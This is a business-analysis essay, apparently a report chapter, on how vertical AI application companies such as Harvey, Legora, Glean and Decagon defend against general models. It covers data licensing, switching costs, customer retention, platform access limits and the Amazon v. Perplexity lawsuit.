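According to *FinLoRA*, a 2025 paper, FinGPT surpassed Bloomberg's own model, BloombergGPT, by cheaply fine-tuning open-weight models on general financial data. In April 2026 Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of terminal products, told A-Team Insight that BloombergGPT had been a research model and that none of the company's products used it. The products run on commercial models, open-weight models and small custom ones. Bloomberg still has valuable data, but it now supplies it to other companies' models when a customer asks a question.

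### Training on the data or looking things up

Thomson Reuters tried a cheaper way to build its own model by training an open-weight model further on its legal content. It launched the result, Thomson, in August 2026. *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the project cost about $40 million over two years, although the final training run cost only about $450,000.

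In Thomson Reuters' own tests, its Thomson model was broadly competitive with leading models when all of them could search only the web. With access to Thomson Reuters content, it was about equal or slightly better. Either the other models had that content too and Thomson's special training added little, or they didn't and access to one of the world's largest legal collections gave Thomson only a small lead. Thomson has used about 10% of the company's information so far, so a later version may do better, but general models will improve too.

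Thomson's low cost may justify it better than its accuracy does. Thomson Reuters (2026) says it trained and runs the model at a fraction of the cost of comparable leading models and has full control over it. The company will use Thomson by default to review large batches of documents, and other developers' models for work they do better. Specialised training can make a model worse at everything else, but the technical report, *Thomson* (2026), describes an improvement on tasks outside law, tax and journalism that surprised the model's developers.

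*NitiBench+* (2026) tests AI models on Thai legal questions, first from memory, then with a tool that searches the laws in force, and finally with the sections of law that the court relied on. Open-weight models working from memory were guessing on most questions. Search helped most models, but six did worse with it. One of them was OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a specialised model that never used the search tool. Specialised training may not be the cause, because Qwen3-8B, a small general model, never used it either. But a company that trains a legal model without teaching it to use a legal search tool could end up with a worse product than one that rents a general model. Thomson Reuters did train its Thomson model to use its Westlaw research service.

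### Experts and synthetic data as substitutes

A rival without customers can pay experts to write the examples it needs. Hundreds of specialists helped Thomson Reuters set training goals, write legal questions and judge answers without knowing which model had produced them. If the rival hires lawyers at $200 an hour and each writes and checks two examples an hour, the 90,000 reviews it needs to match the leader in the earlier table would cost $9 million. A small start-up couldn't afford this, but Anthropic easily could. The examples might also be better than a log of user corrections, since busy users often ignore a bad suggestion without fixing it.

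Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, cost even less. They work best when a computer can check the answers. With code, it can run the program and discard the example if the program fails, which helps explain how Cursor could train Composer on so many synthetic coding tasks. A computer can't test whether a customer will accept a contract clause, but a developer can still delete the liability cap from a sound agreement and train a model to notice that it is missing.

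Experts and synthetic data can replace much of an annotated collection or a log of corrections, but not a customer's private records, such as the terms a particular supplier agreed to last March. This is awkward for application companies, because the data that rivals find hardest to replace belong to the customer.

### Legal collections for rent

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have a stronger claim to their data than most start-ups. Westlaw contains more than 40,000 databases and over 150 years of publishing and editorial work. A federal appeals court has ruled against a defunct legal research start-up in a dispute over Westlaw's content, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to come up in pending AI cases almost immediately.

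The owners of such collections now offer them through other companies' AI products. Mandal and Sinha's *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape* describes several of these deals. Harvey can check its answers against LexisNexis's case law, Legora has an agreement with Wolters Kluwer, and Claude for Legal connects to Westlaw.

Harvey's access to LexisNexis improves its product, and a competitor with no legal library would struggle. But Harvey's best-funded competitors, including Anthropic, have legal libraries too. The owner of a collection is in a better position than the companies that license it. If ten applications could each charge $50 more for a product that includes the collection, the owner could set its fee close to $50. An application company would need an exclusive licence to stop competitors from using the collection, and the owner would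 want to be paid for the customers it gave up.

Financial data are becoming available in the same way. Third Bridge sells more than 100,000 interviews with industry experts, which its customers can read through Bloomberg, ChatGPT, Claude and several start-ups' products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (September 2026) describes a product with built-in premium data and access to data that a firm already subscribes to. Bloomberg lets paying subscribers connect AI agents to its terminal through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, according to WatersTechnology's *Agentic AI comes to Bloomberg Terminal via Anthropic protocol*. Bloomberg still gets its subscription fee, but an application company can no longer count on being the only convenient way to ask questions about the data.

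A lawsuit suggests that even Westlaw's collection may not be enough to deter rivals. Law360 Pulse's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* reports that a California law firm has accused Thomson Reuters of buying Casetext, an AI research tool, for $650 million and closing it to protect Westlaw. If the accusation is true, Thomson Reuters saw a company with a much smaller collection as a serious threat. But it may simply have wanted Casetext's technology and staff.

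### Accordance

Accordance, a start-up founded in 2024, sells AI to tax accountants. Mandal and Sinha describe a collection of tax laws, accounting standards, court precedents and international treaties, which the product cites in its answers. For each project, the product also keeps the accounting firm's earlier conclusions and facts about the client. An accountant could ask whether a client still qualifies for a deduction and get an answer based on current law and what the firm decided last year.

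Mandal and Sinha rank this combination as the second strongest of five product moats because it contains information that a general model never saw in training. That is a good reason to expect better answers from Accordance than from a general model on its own, but rivals might be able to offer the same thing. Tax laws are public, so a competitor could assemble a similar library, and the client files belong to the accounting firm, which could connect them to Claude.

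A customer's history of past conclusions is probably Accordance's best protection, since it grows with use and a new product would start without it. But it improves the product only for that customer, so it won't help Accordance win the next accounting firm. The company has raised $13 million and has more than 50 teams of accountants as customers. A much better test of its protection than either figure would be how many of those teams renew after a rival offers to import their files.

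### Kirkland & Ellis

Some customers would rather build the product themselves. Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the world's highest-revenue law firm, has set aside $500 million for its own AI platform. The firm's chair, Jon Ballis, told the Financial Times that the platform should capture the lawyers' "collective intelligence", according to AI Directory's summary of the interview. Kirkland will still pay for outside AI tools, but it doesn't want to rely only on tools that its competitors can buy.

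This is a direct problem for companies like Harvey. If Harvey learned from Kirkland's work and used the lessons to improve its product for everyone, Kirkland would be paying to help other law firms catch up. Such a customer has the most reason to forbid the kind of learning that Hagiu and Wright find most profitable for a seller.

Kirkland was using its own database of past mergers and acquisitions, CTRAN, to spot trends in deal terms almost ten years ago, according to Legal IT Insider. More than 250 of the firm's lawyers, including about 100 equity partners, are now involved in the AI work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026). The data company Palantir is providing the underlying technology, but Private Equity Wire reports that outside partners won't have access to confidential client data.

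The $500 million is only planned spending, and Kirkland could easily end up with a system worse than Harvey's. Few firms could afford to try. But Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* mentions others that are building systems on their own knowledge with a model developer's help. Clifford Chance and Crowell & Moring use OpenAI's models, and Freshfields is working with Anthropic.

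A smaller firm may not need to train a model. Thomson Reuters suggests organising closed cases, standard clauses and internal guides into a searchable collection and connecting it to a retrieval system. Many firms would need to hire someone to set this up and maintain it. An application company could sell that service, but the firm could take its documents to another supplier when the contract ended.

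## Workflow integration and the cost of switching

A law firm that changes AI suppliers can take its documents with it, but it has to connect the new product to its other software, rewrite its instructions, retrain its lawyers and check that everything works. The money, time and risk make up its switching cost. If that cost is high enough, a customer will stay even when a competitor sells something cheaper or better, so application companies try hard to make their products part of their customers' daily work.

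### What a customer would have to redo

Suppose an employer has used the contract reviewer for two years. The product reads agreements from the employer's contract store and saves marked-up copies there. A competitor can build the same connector, and may already have one for other customers, but the employer's IT staff would still have to approve and set it up.

The legal team has also set up the product to follow its own rules, such as when to reject unlimited liability and who can approve an exception. A competitor can offer an equally good tool for writing procedures, but the tool won't come with this team's rules. Moving them is fairly easy if the team also keeps them in an ordinary document, but if they exist only as settings in the old product, along with two years of small corrections, somebody has to reconstruct them.

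The product stores half-finished reviews and notes on what the team decided about each supplier. A competitor can't copy any of this without the customer's help, and the customer can move only what it can export.

Staff training and reliability tests don't transfer to a new product, because it will make different mistakes. The lawyers would have to learn again which warnings to trust, and their employer would have to measure the error rate on real contracts again. The need to retest protects the old supplier less than it seems to, because a careful customer already repeats the tests whenever the supplier adopts a new model, and can conveniently try a competitor on the same contracts then.

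### When it pays to leave

A customer who weighs only the money should leave when

present value of the rival's advantage > switching cost.

Suppose a firm has 200 seats at $100 a month, so it pays $240,000 a year. A rival that is 30% cheaper would save it $72,000 a year, or $216,000 over three years. Discounted at 10% a year, those savings have a present value (what they are worth today) of about $179,000. The firm would therefore switch if doing so cost $150,000, but stay if it cost $300,000.

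These invented figures show how the cost could come to either amount:

| | Difficult switch | Easier switch |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting other software | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Rewriting and checking 40 procedures | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Training 200 lawyers | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Testing the new product | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Keeping the old product for two more months | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $150,000 |

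The switch is easier if the new product already has the right connectors, an AI agent drafts the procedures for lawyers to check, and training takes two hours instead of four.

The seller may have to cut its price even if the customer stays. A switching cost of $150,000, spread over three years, lets the seller charge $50,000 a year more than the rival, or about $21 more per seat each month. Since the rival charges $70, the seller would have to lower its price from $100 to just under $91.

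The rival can also pay part of the switching cost. In the difficult case, its offer falls $84,000 short, which equals six months of its fees, so slightly more than six free months would win the customer.

A better product can overcome switching costs faster than a cheaper one. If the rival charged the same price but saved each lawyer another hour a month, worth $100, the firm would gain $240,000 a year and recover even the $300,000 in fifteen months. The old supplier is safer if the improvement comes from a model it can also buy.

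### Harvey and Legora

Large law firms keep their clients' files in document-management systems such as iManage. Harvey's connection to iManage preserves "ethical walls", which stop lawyers who work for one client from seeing another's files, according to Mandal and Sinha. It also saves drafts to the right client matter with their version history. Firms can encode their own methods in Harvey's Workflow Builder, and Harvey worked with LexisNexis on workflows for two common American court filings, motions to dismiss and motions for summary judgment.

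Harvey's Swedish competitor, Legora, offers much the same. It connects to the document systems iManage and NetDocuments and works inside Microsoft Word and Outlook. In May 2026 it introduced aOS, which coordinates its agents and draws on a firm's precedents, review instructions and standard clauses (Move the Needle, *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms*, 2026). It gets American legal content from Wolters Kluwer and has a deal with Tirant lo Blanch for Spanish, Portuguese and Latin American sources.

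Harvey and Legora announced nearly identical products in the same week of October 2026, both called Intake. LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026) describes each as a "front door" through which a company's employees send requests to its legal team. Legora's version works in Slack, the workplace chat service. It asks for missing information and follows the legal team's instructions to draft a reply, which a lawyer then reviews. Harvey's version also runs an agent and brings in a lawyer when needed.

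Neither Harvey nor Legora can gain much of a lead from a feature that the other launches the same week, but both can use it to raise switching costs. Harvey lets employees outside the legal team track their requests without a paid seat, so a customer that left would also have to change how those employees work. Legora's use of Slack may raise switching costs less, since employees could send requests to a different product there without learning much.

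Both companies report rapid growth. The figures in the table come from Harvey (2026), a post by Harvey's co-founder quoted in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026), and Legora's October announcement, reported in *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | Harvey, September 2026 | Legora, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $15.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
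| Annual recurring revenue | over $400 million | over $200 million |
| Valuation as a multiple of that revenue | up to 39 | up to 44 |
| Customers | more than 3,000 | more than 2,400 |
| Large American law firms | 80% of the top 100 | more than half of the top 50 |

Harvey's and Legora's high valuations don't show that their customers are locked in. Clio, an older legal software company, had more recurring revenue than either in April 2026, at $500 million, but investors had valued it at only $5 billion the previous November, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*. Investors are probably paying for Harvey's and Legora's faster growth.

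At least six of the top 50 law firms must use both Harvey and Legora, because at most 20 of the top 100 don't use Harvey and at least 26 of the top 50 use Legora. In July 2025, Artificial Lawyer's *Mishcon Picks Legora As Market Share Battle Continues* (2025) predicted that most large firms would want only one broad AI platform. A firm that already pays for both has done much of the work of switching. If one supplier raises its price, the firm can give more of its lawyers seats with the other.

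Prices also suggest that customers have a choice. Sacra estimates that Harvey charges about $1,200 per seat each month and Legora about a fifth of that, before discounts. It reports that both offer contracts as short as six months and for as few as five seats, and that Legora's average contract has fallen from about $280,000 a year to about $100,000. Some of that fall may come from selling to smaller customers, but a supplier has little reason to discount heavily if its customers can't easily leave.

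At Harvey's estimated price, 200 seats would cost $2.88 million a year. Switching to a competitor that charges 30% less would save $864,000 a year, which would cover a $300,000 switching cost in just over four months. An expensive product therefore needs much deeper integration than a cheap one to keep its customers.

### Customers who prepare to leave

A&O Shearman, a large international law firm, announced its firm-wide use of Harvey in February 2023. David Wakeling, its head of AI advisory work, worries about putting a lot of knowledge into a system and being stuck with it when something better appears. He said the firm still builds workflows in Harvey but has "a plan of portability", according to Law360's *Legal AI Adopters Say Strategy, Not Software, Drives Results* (2026). He said this at Harvey's own event, so Harvey presumably knows that one of its best-known customers is prepared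 to leave. The firm also worked with Harvey and Microsoft to build ContractMatrix, a contract tool designed so that the underlying model can be replaced while everything else stays the same.

Some customers have already changed products. Addleshaw Goddard, a London firm, adopted Thomson Reuters' legal assistant CoCounsel in 2023 and later replaced it with Legora, though Law360's *CoCounsel Loses Some Early Adopters As Competition Grows* reports that the firm wouldn't rule out returning to CoCounsel. A small nonprofit law firm in Maryland moved from CoCounsel to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. These are only two customers, but they show that a law firm can leave a legal AI product within a few years of adopting it, and that general products are enough for some.

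Other customers stay for reasons that have little to do with integration. An unnamed executive told Asplund, in *Director of Innovation at large law firm*, that large firms were choosing Harvey over Legora mainly because their clients asked for it by name, not because it was better. A firm might keep Harvey for that reason even if switching were easy.

Some customers also gain so much from a product that a competitor's discount hardly matters. Markel, an insurer, gave Harvey to a team that insures mergers and acquisitions. An executive said at the same Harvey event that the team's revenue grew from $19 million to $50 million in eight months. Harvey may not have caused all of that growth, but a team growing that fast would probably not risk an interruption to save 30% on software.

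### Decagon and Sierra

Decagon sells AI agents that answer customers' questions by chat and telephone. For Chime, an American online banking company, it encoded procedures such as replacing a stolen card or tracking a direct deposit. Decagon reports its agents take more than a million calls a month and resolve over 70% of chats. Chime's support costs fell by 60%, a figure Mandal and Sinha trace to Chime's 2025 share prospectus.

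No model could follow Chime's exact procedure for a lost card unless Chime provided it, but Chime can also give that procedure to another supplier. Mandal and Sinha write that Sierra, a leading competitor, encodes procedures in the same way, and that buyers run "bake-offs", trials in which suppliers compete for the contract.

Customer service suits such trials because the buyer can count how many requests each agent resolves. Comparing two legal products is harder because a lawyer has to read the drafts and may not discover a mistake for years. Chime's customers also need no training, since they call and explain the problem, so a new supplier would mostly have to win over the small team that manages the agents.

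Decagon still has some protection once its agents are running. Suppose the agents start with 50 written procedures, and Chime's staff add 400 corrections over two years as unusual cases expose gaps. A rival that receives only the original 50 procedures will repeat mistakes that Decagon's agents no longer make. If Chime keeps its own list of corrections and uses it to test every supplier, Decagon loses most of this advantage.

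### A ranking of five moats

In June 2026 Mandal and Sinha ranked five ways for a specialised AI product to resist competitors. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. workflows and user experience, as at Decagon
2. a specialised harness and tools, as at Harvey and Legora
3. built-in compliance with regulations
4. a "Brain" that combines curated data with the customer's own history, as at Accordance
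5. the embedded judgement of expert practitioners

The order is a reasonable guide to what competitors can copy. Mandal and Sinha expect a well-funded rival to eventually build integrations that match Harvey's, but years of expert decisions would be much harder to reproduce.

The evidence for this ranking is weak, however. Mandal and Sinha chose a few companies and described them largely from the companies' own websites, their investors' announcements and press reports. They don't compare these companies with others that had the same assets and failed, and they have no data on renewals. They give no company as an example of the strongest moat, and call such judgement "very hard to codify today". Accordance, their example of the second-strongest, has far fewer customers than Harvey and Legora, whose moat ranks two places lower. Accordance is younger and may catch up, but so far the ranking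 hasn't predicted which companies do well.

The ranking also mixes protection against copying with protection against customers leaving. A workflow can be easy for a rival to copy but still hard for a customer to move, because the customer has to supply its rules again and retest the result. Mandal and Sinha acknowledge this when they describe the workflows that Decagon and Sierra build for each client as a source of "stickiness". The work of switching keeps existing customers but doesn't help win new ones, who have to do setup work whichever product they choose.

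### Why leaving is getting cheaper

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol reduces the cost of connecting a new product. Without a common standard, ten AI products that each need to reach twenty business systems require 200 connectors. With the protocol, each business system provides one "server" and each AI product includes one "client". Any client can use any server, so 30 pieces of software are enough. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, counted well over 5,000 servers by August 2025. They argue that the protocol lets small firms rent tools they would otherwise have to build, and makes it easier for customers to change models.

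The protocol can't open a system whose owner wants to keep it closed. Moure and colleagues point out that each service decides what data to offer, and that Slack, Reddit and Facebook restrict outside access. A service might also let a product read a record but not change it, so a customer could connect a new contract reviewer in an afternoon and then find that it can't save its work.

Many legal software companies have let outside AI products connect to their systems. When OpenAI released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 for legal work, in September 2026, it announced 26 ChatGPT plugins from legal software companies. The four companies it named were Harvey, Legora, Thomson Reuters and iManage, according to *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026). Claude for Legal has similar connections. Harvey's link to iManage may still work better than OpenAI's, but law firms no longer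 need Harvey to use AI with their files.

Coding agents make it cheaper to rebuild a product as well as its connectors. Mike, an open-source project, is meant to reproduce what Harvey and Legora do at a fraction of the price. eva, a legal technology newsletter, calls it "vibe-coded", meaning its maker had AI write the code from descriptions in plain language. About 3,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. The bookmarks are a sign of curiosity, but a law firm would still need someone to secure the software, maintain it and answer for its mistakes.

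Customers can also use coding agents to build their own products. *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) lists this among the main threats to application companies, but doesn't measure how often it happens. Suppose an in-house contract reviewer takes three engineers to maintain, each costing $200,000 a year. A firm that pays $240,000 a year for 200 seats would lose money by building its own. A firm with 2,000 seats at the same price would pay $2.4 million, so it could save up to $1.8 million a year, less the cost of inference. If coding agents allow one engineer to do the work of three, even the smaller firm could roughly break even. Application companies therefore risk losing their largest customers to in-house products first.

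Kirkland & Ellis, which plans a $500 million system, is an extreme case. Most customers seem to combine buying and building. The bank UBS uses Harvey alongside tools it built itself. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, has usually preferred to buy, and its chief operating officer, Emma Dowden, said that maintaining in-house systems can cost "millions of pounds". But Dowden also told Harvey's forum that AI agents were increasing the need to build, because the firm has to adapt tools to its own data, as Law360 reports.

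Companies don't always switch suppliers when the savings would outweigh the cost. UBS required its AI projects to return at least 140% within a year. If it applied the same rule to changing suppliers, it would reject a $150,000 switch that saved $72,000 a year, even though the savings would cover the cost in just over two years. Managers also have other projects to fund, and replacing software that works rarely helps their careers.

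### Memory that stays behind

Some switching costs are rising as AI products remember more from each customer's conversations, uploaded files and coding sessions. Moure and colleagues warn that this can lock customers in when they can't export the accumulated information.

Stored documents don't necessarily make it hard to switch products. Harvey lets users store up to 100,000 documents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026), but a law firm usually has the originals in its own document system. An AI product's inferences about the firm's clients and lawyers are harder to move. It may have learned that one client hates long emails, or that a certain partner always rewrites the indemnity clause, and perhaps nobody at the firm has written these things down.

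The firm could ask the old product to list everything it remembers, then give that list to the new one. This would help, but the list might leave out things that mattered only in rare cases, and a different model might interpret the same note differently. Moure and colleagues found in 2025 that software for sharing memory between products existed, but that there was no standard for what the shared memory should contain or how to keep it secure. They propose using the Model Context Protocol for this. An application company has a reason not to cooperate, since doing so would make it easier for customers to leave.

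An application company can also make switching harder by placing its own staff with customers. Harvey planned to spend part of the $200 million it raised in March 2026 on legal engineers who work inside customers' organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). These engineers make it easier for a new customer to start, and they build procedures that the customer would lose by switching.

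Memory of users' habits protects whichever company holds it, and that may be the model developer. If lawyers do most of their work in ChatGPT and use Harvey through a plugin, OpenAI could learn their habits while Harvey might see only the requests they send it. Harvey would then be easier to replace than ChatGPT.

### How many customers stay

If integration works, customers should keep paying. Gross revenue retention is the share of revenue from existing customers that a company still has a year later, after cancellations and downgrades. Net revenue retention also counts any additional spending by the remaining customers, so it can exceed 100%.

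The largest comparison, Poyar's *The AI churn wave*, found poor retention among AI products. It used 2025 data on about 200 companies built around AI, 2,700 traditional software companies that sell to businesses and 600 that sell to consumers. The retention figures cover companies with at least $250,000 in annual recurring revenue. The typical AI company had gross retention of 40%, which means it lost about 7.4% of its existing revenue every month. Its net retention was 48%, close to the 49% for consumer software and far below the 82% for business software. ChartMogul, which sells subscription-tracking software, published the study and employs Poyar as its analyst-in-residence.

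The results varied a lot with price:

| Monthly price of the AI product | Gross retention | Net retention |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 23% | 32% |
| $50 to $249 | 45% | 61% |
| Over $250 | 70% | 85% |

Poyar found that the most expensive AI products retained revenue about as well as ordinary business software. One explanation is that companies integrate expensive products more deeply into their work. But expensive products also tend to have larger customers and longer contracts, and customers with annual contracts can't leave partway through the year. Across the software companies, Poyar reports net retention 10 to 20 points higher on annual plans than on monthly ones. To isolate the effect of integration, a study would have to compare customers who pay the same price under the same kind of contract but have connected different numbers of systems to the product.

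"Tourists", who try a product out of curiosity and soon leave, also lower average retention. Gross retention among the AI companies rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% in September, and Poyar suspects that many tourists had gone by then. The venture capital firm a16z therefore treats a customer's first three months as part of acquisition and measures retention after that. Suppose 100 people subscribe, 40 leave within three months and nine more leave over the next year. Of the original subscribers, 51% remain, but of those who stayed past the third month, 85% remain. The second figure is a better indicator of switching costs, because tourists never integrated the product into their work. It also makes AI companies look better, which suits a16z as an investor in them.

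A smaller 2025 survey of software companies, by the investment bank KeyBanc and the venture capital firm Sapphire, which has since invested in Harvey, gives a much more favourable result. Gross retention was 87% in a group of 52 AI companies and 85% among companies that were merely interested in AI, according to SuccessCoaching's *III. The Evidence*. The AI group's gross retention was also slightly higher in both earlier years that SuccessCoaching's *IV. The Proof* reports. But the group included established software companies that had added AI to their products, so its customers may have stayed for the older software. The AI group's net retention was slightly lower, at 100% against 102%. SuccessCoaching suggests that customers who get more done with AI need fewer staff, so they stop buying seats.

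Older software is also keeping fewer of its customers. Aleph's *What's a good gross revenue retention (GRR) rate?* (2026) reports that median gross retention fell from 88% to 84% in 2025, in a sample of 342 business software and AI companies. Aleph, which sells financial planning software, produced the figures with the research firm Benchmarkit. The drop is consistent with easier switching, but tighter budgets could also have caused it.

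Harvey and Legora are too young for their growth to show whether customers will stay. Legora added its latest $100 million of recurring revenue in less than six months, so about half of its total in October 2026 was less than six months old. Even on the six-month contracts that Sacra describes, the customers behind that new revenue had not yet had to decide whether to renew.

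## Permission to read records, take actions and meet legal duties

A model upgrade doesn't give an AI product permission to read records or act for a customer. If a law firm doesn't renew Harvey, it withdraws Harvey's permission to read its files, and a better model can't restore it. The next version of Claude may understand a salary spreadsheet better than the current one, but it still can't open the spreadsheet unless someone gives it access. It could also fill in a payment form perfectly without having authority over the bank account, or pass a medical exam without being allowed to treat patients.

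Permission therefore looks like a good defence against absorption, though how good depends on who grants it and who else can get it. An employer decides who can read its files. The owner of a platform such as Slack or Amazon decides which software can access it. Legislators and regulators restrict who can do certain kinds of work, and how.

### One search through a company's files

Glean sells a search tool and AI assistant that finds information across an employer's software. The software company GitLab has connected Glean to about a dozen sources, including Gmail, Google Drive, Salesforce and Slack, according to GitLab's *Glean End User Guide*. Suppose a GitLab sales manager asks Glean why a customer cancelled.

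The manager opens Glean through Okta, a service that checks employees' identities. Glean then has to check what the manager may read. A search tool that copies documents into its own index normally keeps a list of permitted readers with each one, and drops any result whose list doesn't include the person searching. For Slack, Glean instead sends the query to Slack with a token, a digital pass the manager has authorised, and Slack returns only messages the manager is allowed to see.

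The software has to remove confidential documents the user isn't allowed to read before a model reads the search results and writes an answer. A model that has read such a document may reveal it even if its instructions forbid this. An audit log should record who asked, which documents the search returned and what the assistant did with them. Without a log, the employer would struggle to investigate a leak.

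Copied access rights can go out of date. Suppose an employee moves from human resources to sales at nine in the morning. Google Drive blocks the salary files immediately, but the search tool doesn't update its copy of the rights until midnight. For fifteen hours, the employee can ask what a colleague earns and get an answer. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. The employee's replacement asks which job offers are outstanding and gets an incomplete list, because the tool still hides some of the files.

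A connector can also copy access rights incorrectly. If a folder is open to everyone in finance except contractors, and the connector copies the rule without the exception, contractors can search the whole folder. Sometimes the original setting is wrong, as when a manager has shared a redundancy plan with the entire company and nobody has noticed because nobody knew where to look. A good AI search could find the plan in seconds, so careful access controls become more valuable as models improve.

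Handling these cases across dozens of systems takes a lot of work, and an employer that has tested one supplier's controls will be reluctant to test another's. But the employer controls the permission and can give the same rights to ChatGPT or to Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise. Access controls therefore protect Glean mainly by making it harder to replace.

### Slack's limits on copying

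An employer's permission to read its messages isn't always enough, because the messages may sit in software that another company controls. Slack, for example, belongs to Salesforce, which also sells AI products. Outside developers had little security under the terms published by Slack (2022), which let Slack end their access without reason or notice, banned them from using that access to compete with Slack, and capped its liability to them at $100.

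Slack tightened its API terms in May 2025, immediately for new applications and from 30 June for existing ones, according to its *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) describes a ban on bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes, and using the data in large language models. Many Slack customers had relied on such copies. Slack offers a live search service in place of bulk exports. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* does allow an application to give the search results to a model to answer a question, but not to store them or train on them.

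Slack says this approach keeps customers' data secure. This is reasonable because a copy can survive after someone deletes the original message, and copied access rights can go out of date. But Glean warned customers that the change would hamper "your ability to use your data", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome.

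The change made Glean's product worse in several ways. Glean's *Slack connector changes* told customers that older connectors, which only copied messages into an index, would become unreliable or stop working after 3 March 2026. Customers that wanted to keep indexing needed a formal exception from Slack. Glean's *Slack Real Time Search best practices* adds that the live search doesn't cover files or canvases, which are Slack's shared documents. Slack's instructions include a permission for searching files, so Glean may be able to add file search. Glean adds its own ranking to Slack's results, but its *Upgrade to Slack RTS* explains that it can't override them, so search quality still depends on Slack.

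Slack also offers search by meaning only to customers whose Slack plan includes its own AI search. For everyone else it matches keywords, so a search for "revenue" won't find a message about "profit". A customer may therefore have to pay Slack more to get good answers from Glean.

Larger competitors face limits too. Google Cloud says Slack supports about ten requests a minute from Gemini Enterprise. At that rate, an agent that needed forty searches to investigate a cancelled contract would take four minutes. Elastic, which sells search software, has no plan to extend its Slack connector to private messages, mainly because of Slack's new terms and rate limits, according to a reply in the forum thread *Supporting private channels and direct messages documents from slack*.

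Suppose a search product is worth $20 a month per user with full access to Slack and $14 without it. Slack could charge the supplier almost $6 per user each month for that access, or refuse it and sell its own search instead. Slack has the moat because it controls the access, even though the supplier has built a useful product. Even if Slack made an exception for Glean but not for Glean's rivals, it could later withdraw that advantage.

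Slack's power has limits, since its customers own their messages and could eventually move to another chat service. They can also build their own tools. Slack (2025) clarified that its rules on distributing applications outside an organisation don't apply to those a customer makes for internal use. Slack is only one of the sources that Glean searches at GitLab, so Glean is still useful there without it. But Salesforce, which owns Slack, is another of those sources.

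### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Glean adapted to the platform's terms, but the AI search company Perplexity tried to operate without Amazon's consent. Its Comet browser includes an agent that can use a customer's Amazon account to compare and buy products. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the agent's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

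Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon also had a commercial reason to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon was developing its own shopping tools, Rufus and Buy For Me.

At first, the main question in the case was whether a customer could authorise the agent without Amazon's agreement. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes how a district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order while considering Perplexity's appeal.

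On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the agent.

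The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws, so it doesn't give agents a general right to shop on any website. It was also an early assessment of Amazon's chances, not a final decision. The judges left open claims that Perplexity had broken a contract, and said that a company might be liable if its own servers contacted the website directly. An agent that runs in a data centre while the customer's laptop is closed might therefore get less protection than Comet.

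Amazon returned to the district court on 21 September with a revised complaint. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what Perplexity's servers did (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The anti-hacking ruling still stood, so no court order kept Comet out of the store while the case continued.

Amazon can block an agent it recognises without winning in court. The evening before it filed the complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant couldn't see passwords. Meta has far more money than Perplexity and trains its own models, but neither advantage helped it get past the block.

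Amazon has similar rules for the businesses that sell on its site. Since March 2026, their automated tools have had to identify themselves and stop if Amazon asks, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*. Other retailers may be less strict. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* cites 2025 research which found that large American and British retailers generally did not block AI bots, with Amazon the main exception.

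If Perplexity eventually wins, its competitors will benefit too, since any of them could build an agent that works through the customer's computer. An exclusive agreement with Amazon would protect Perplexity much better, but Amazon has little reason to offer one while it sells its own assistants.

### Compliance in financial advice

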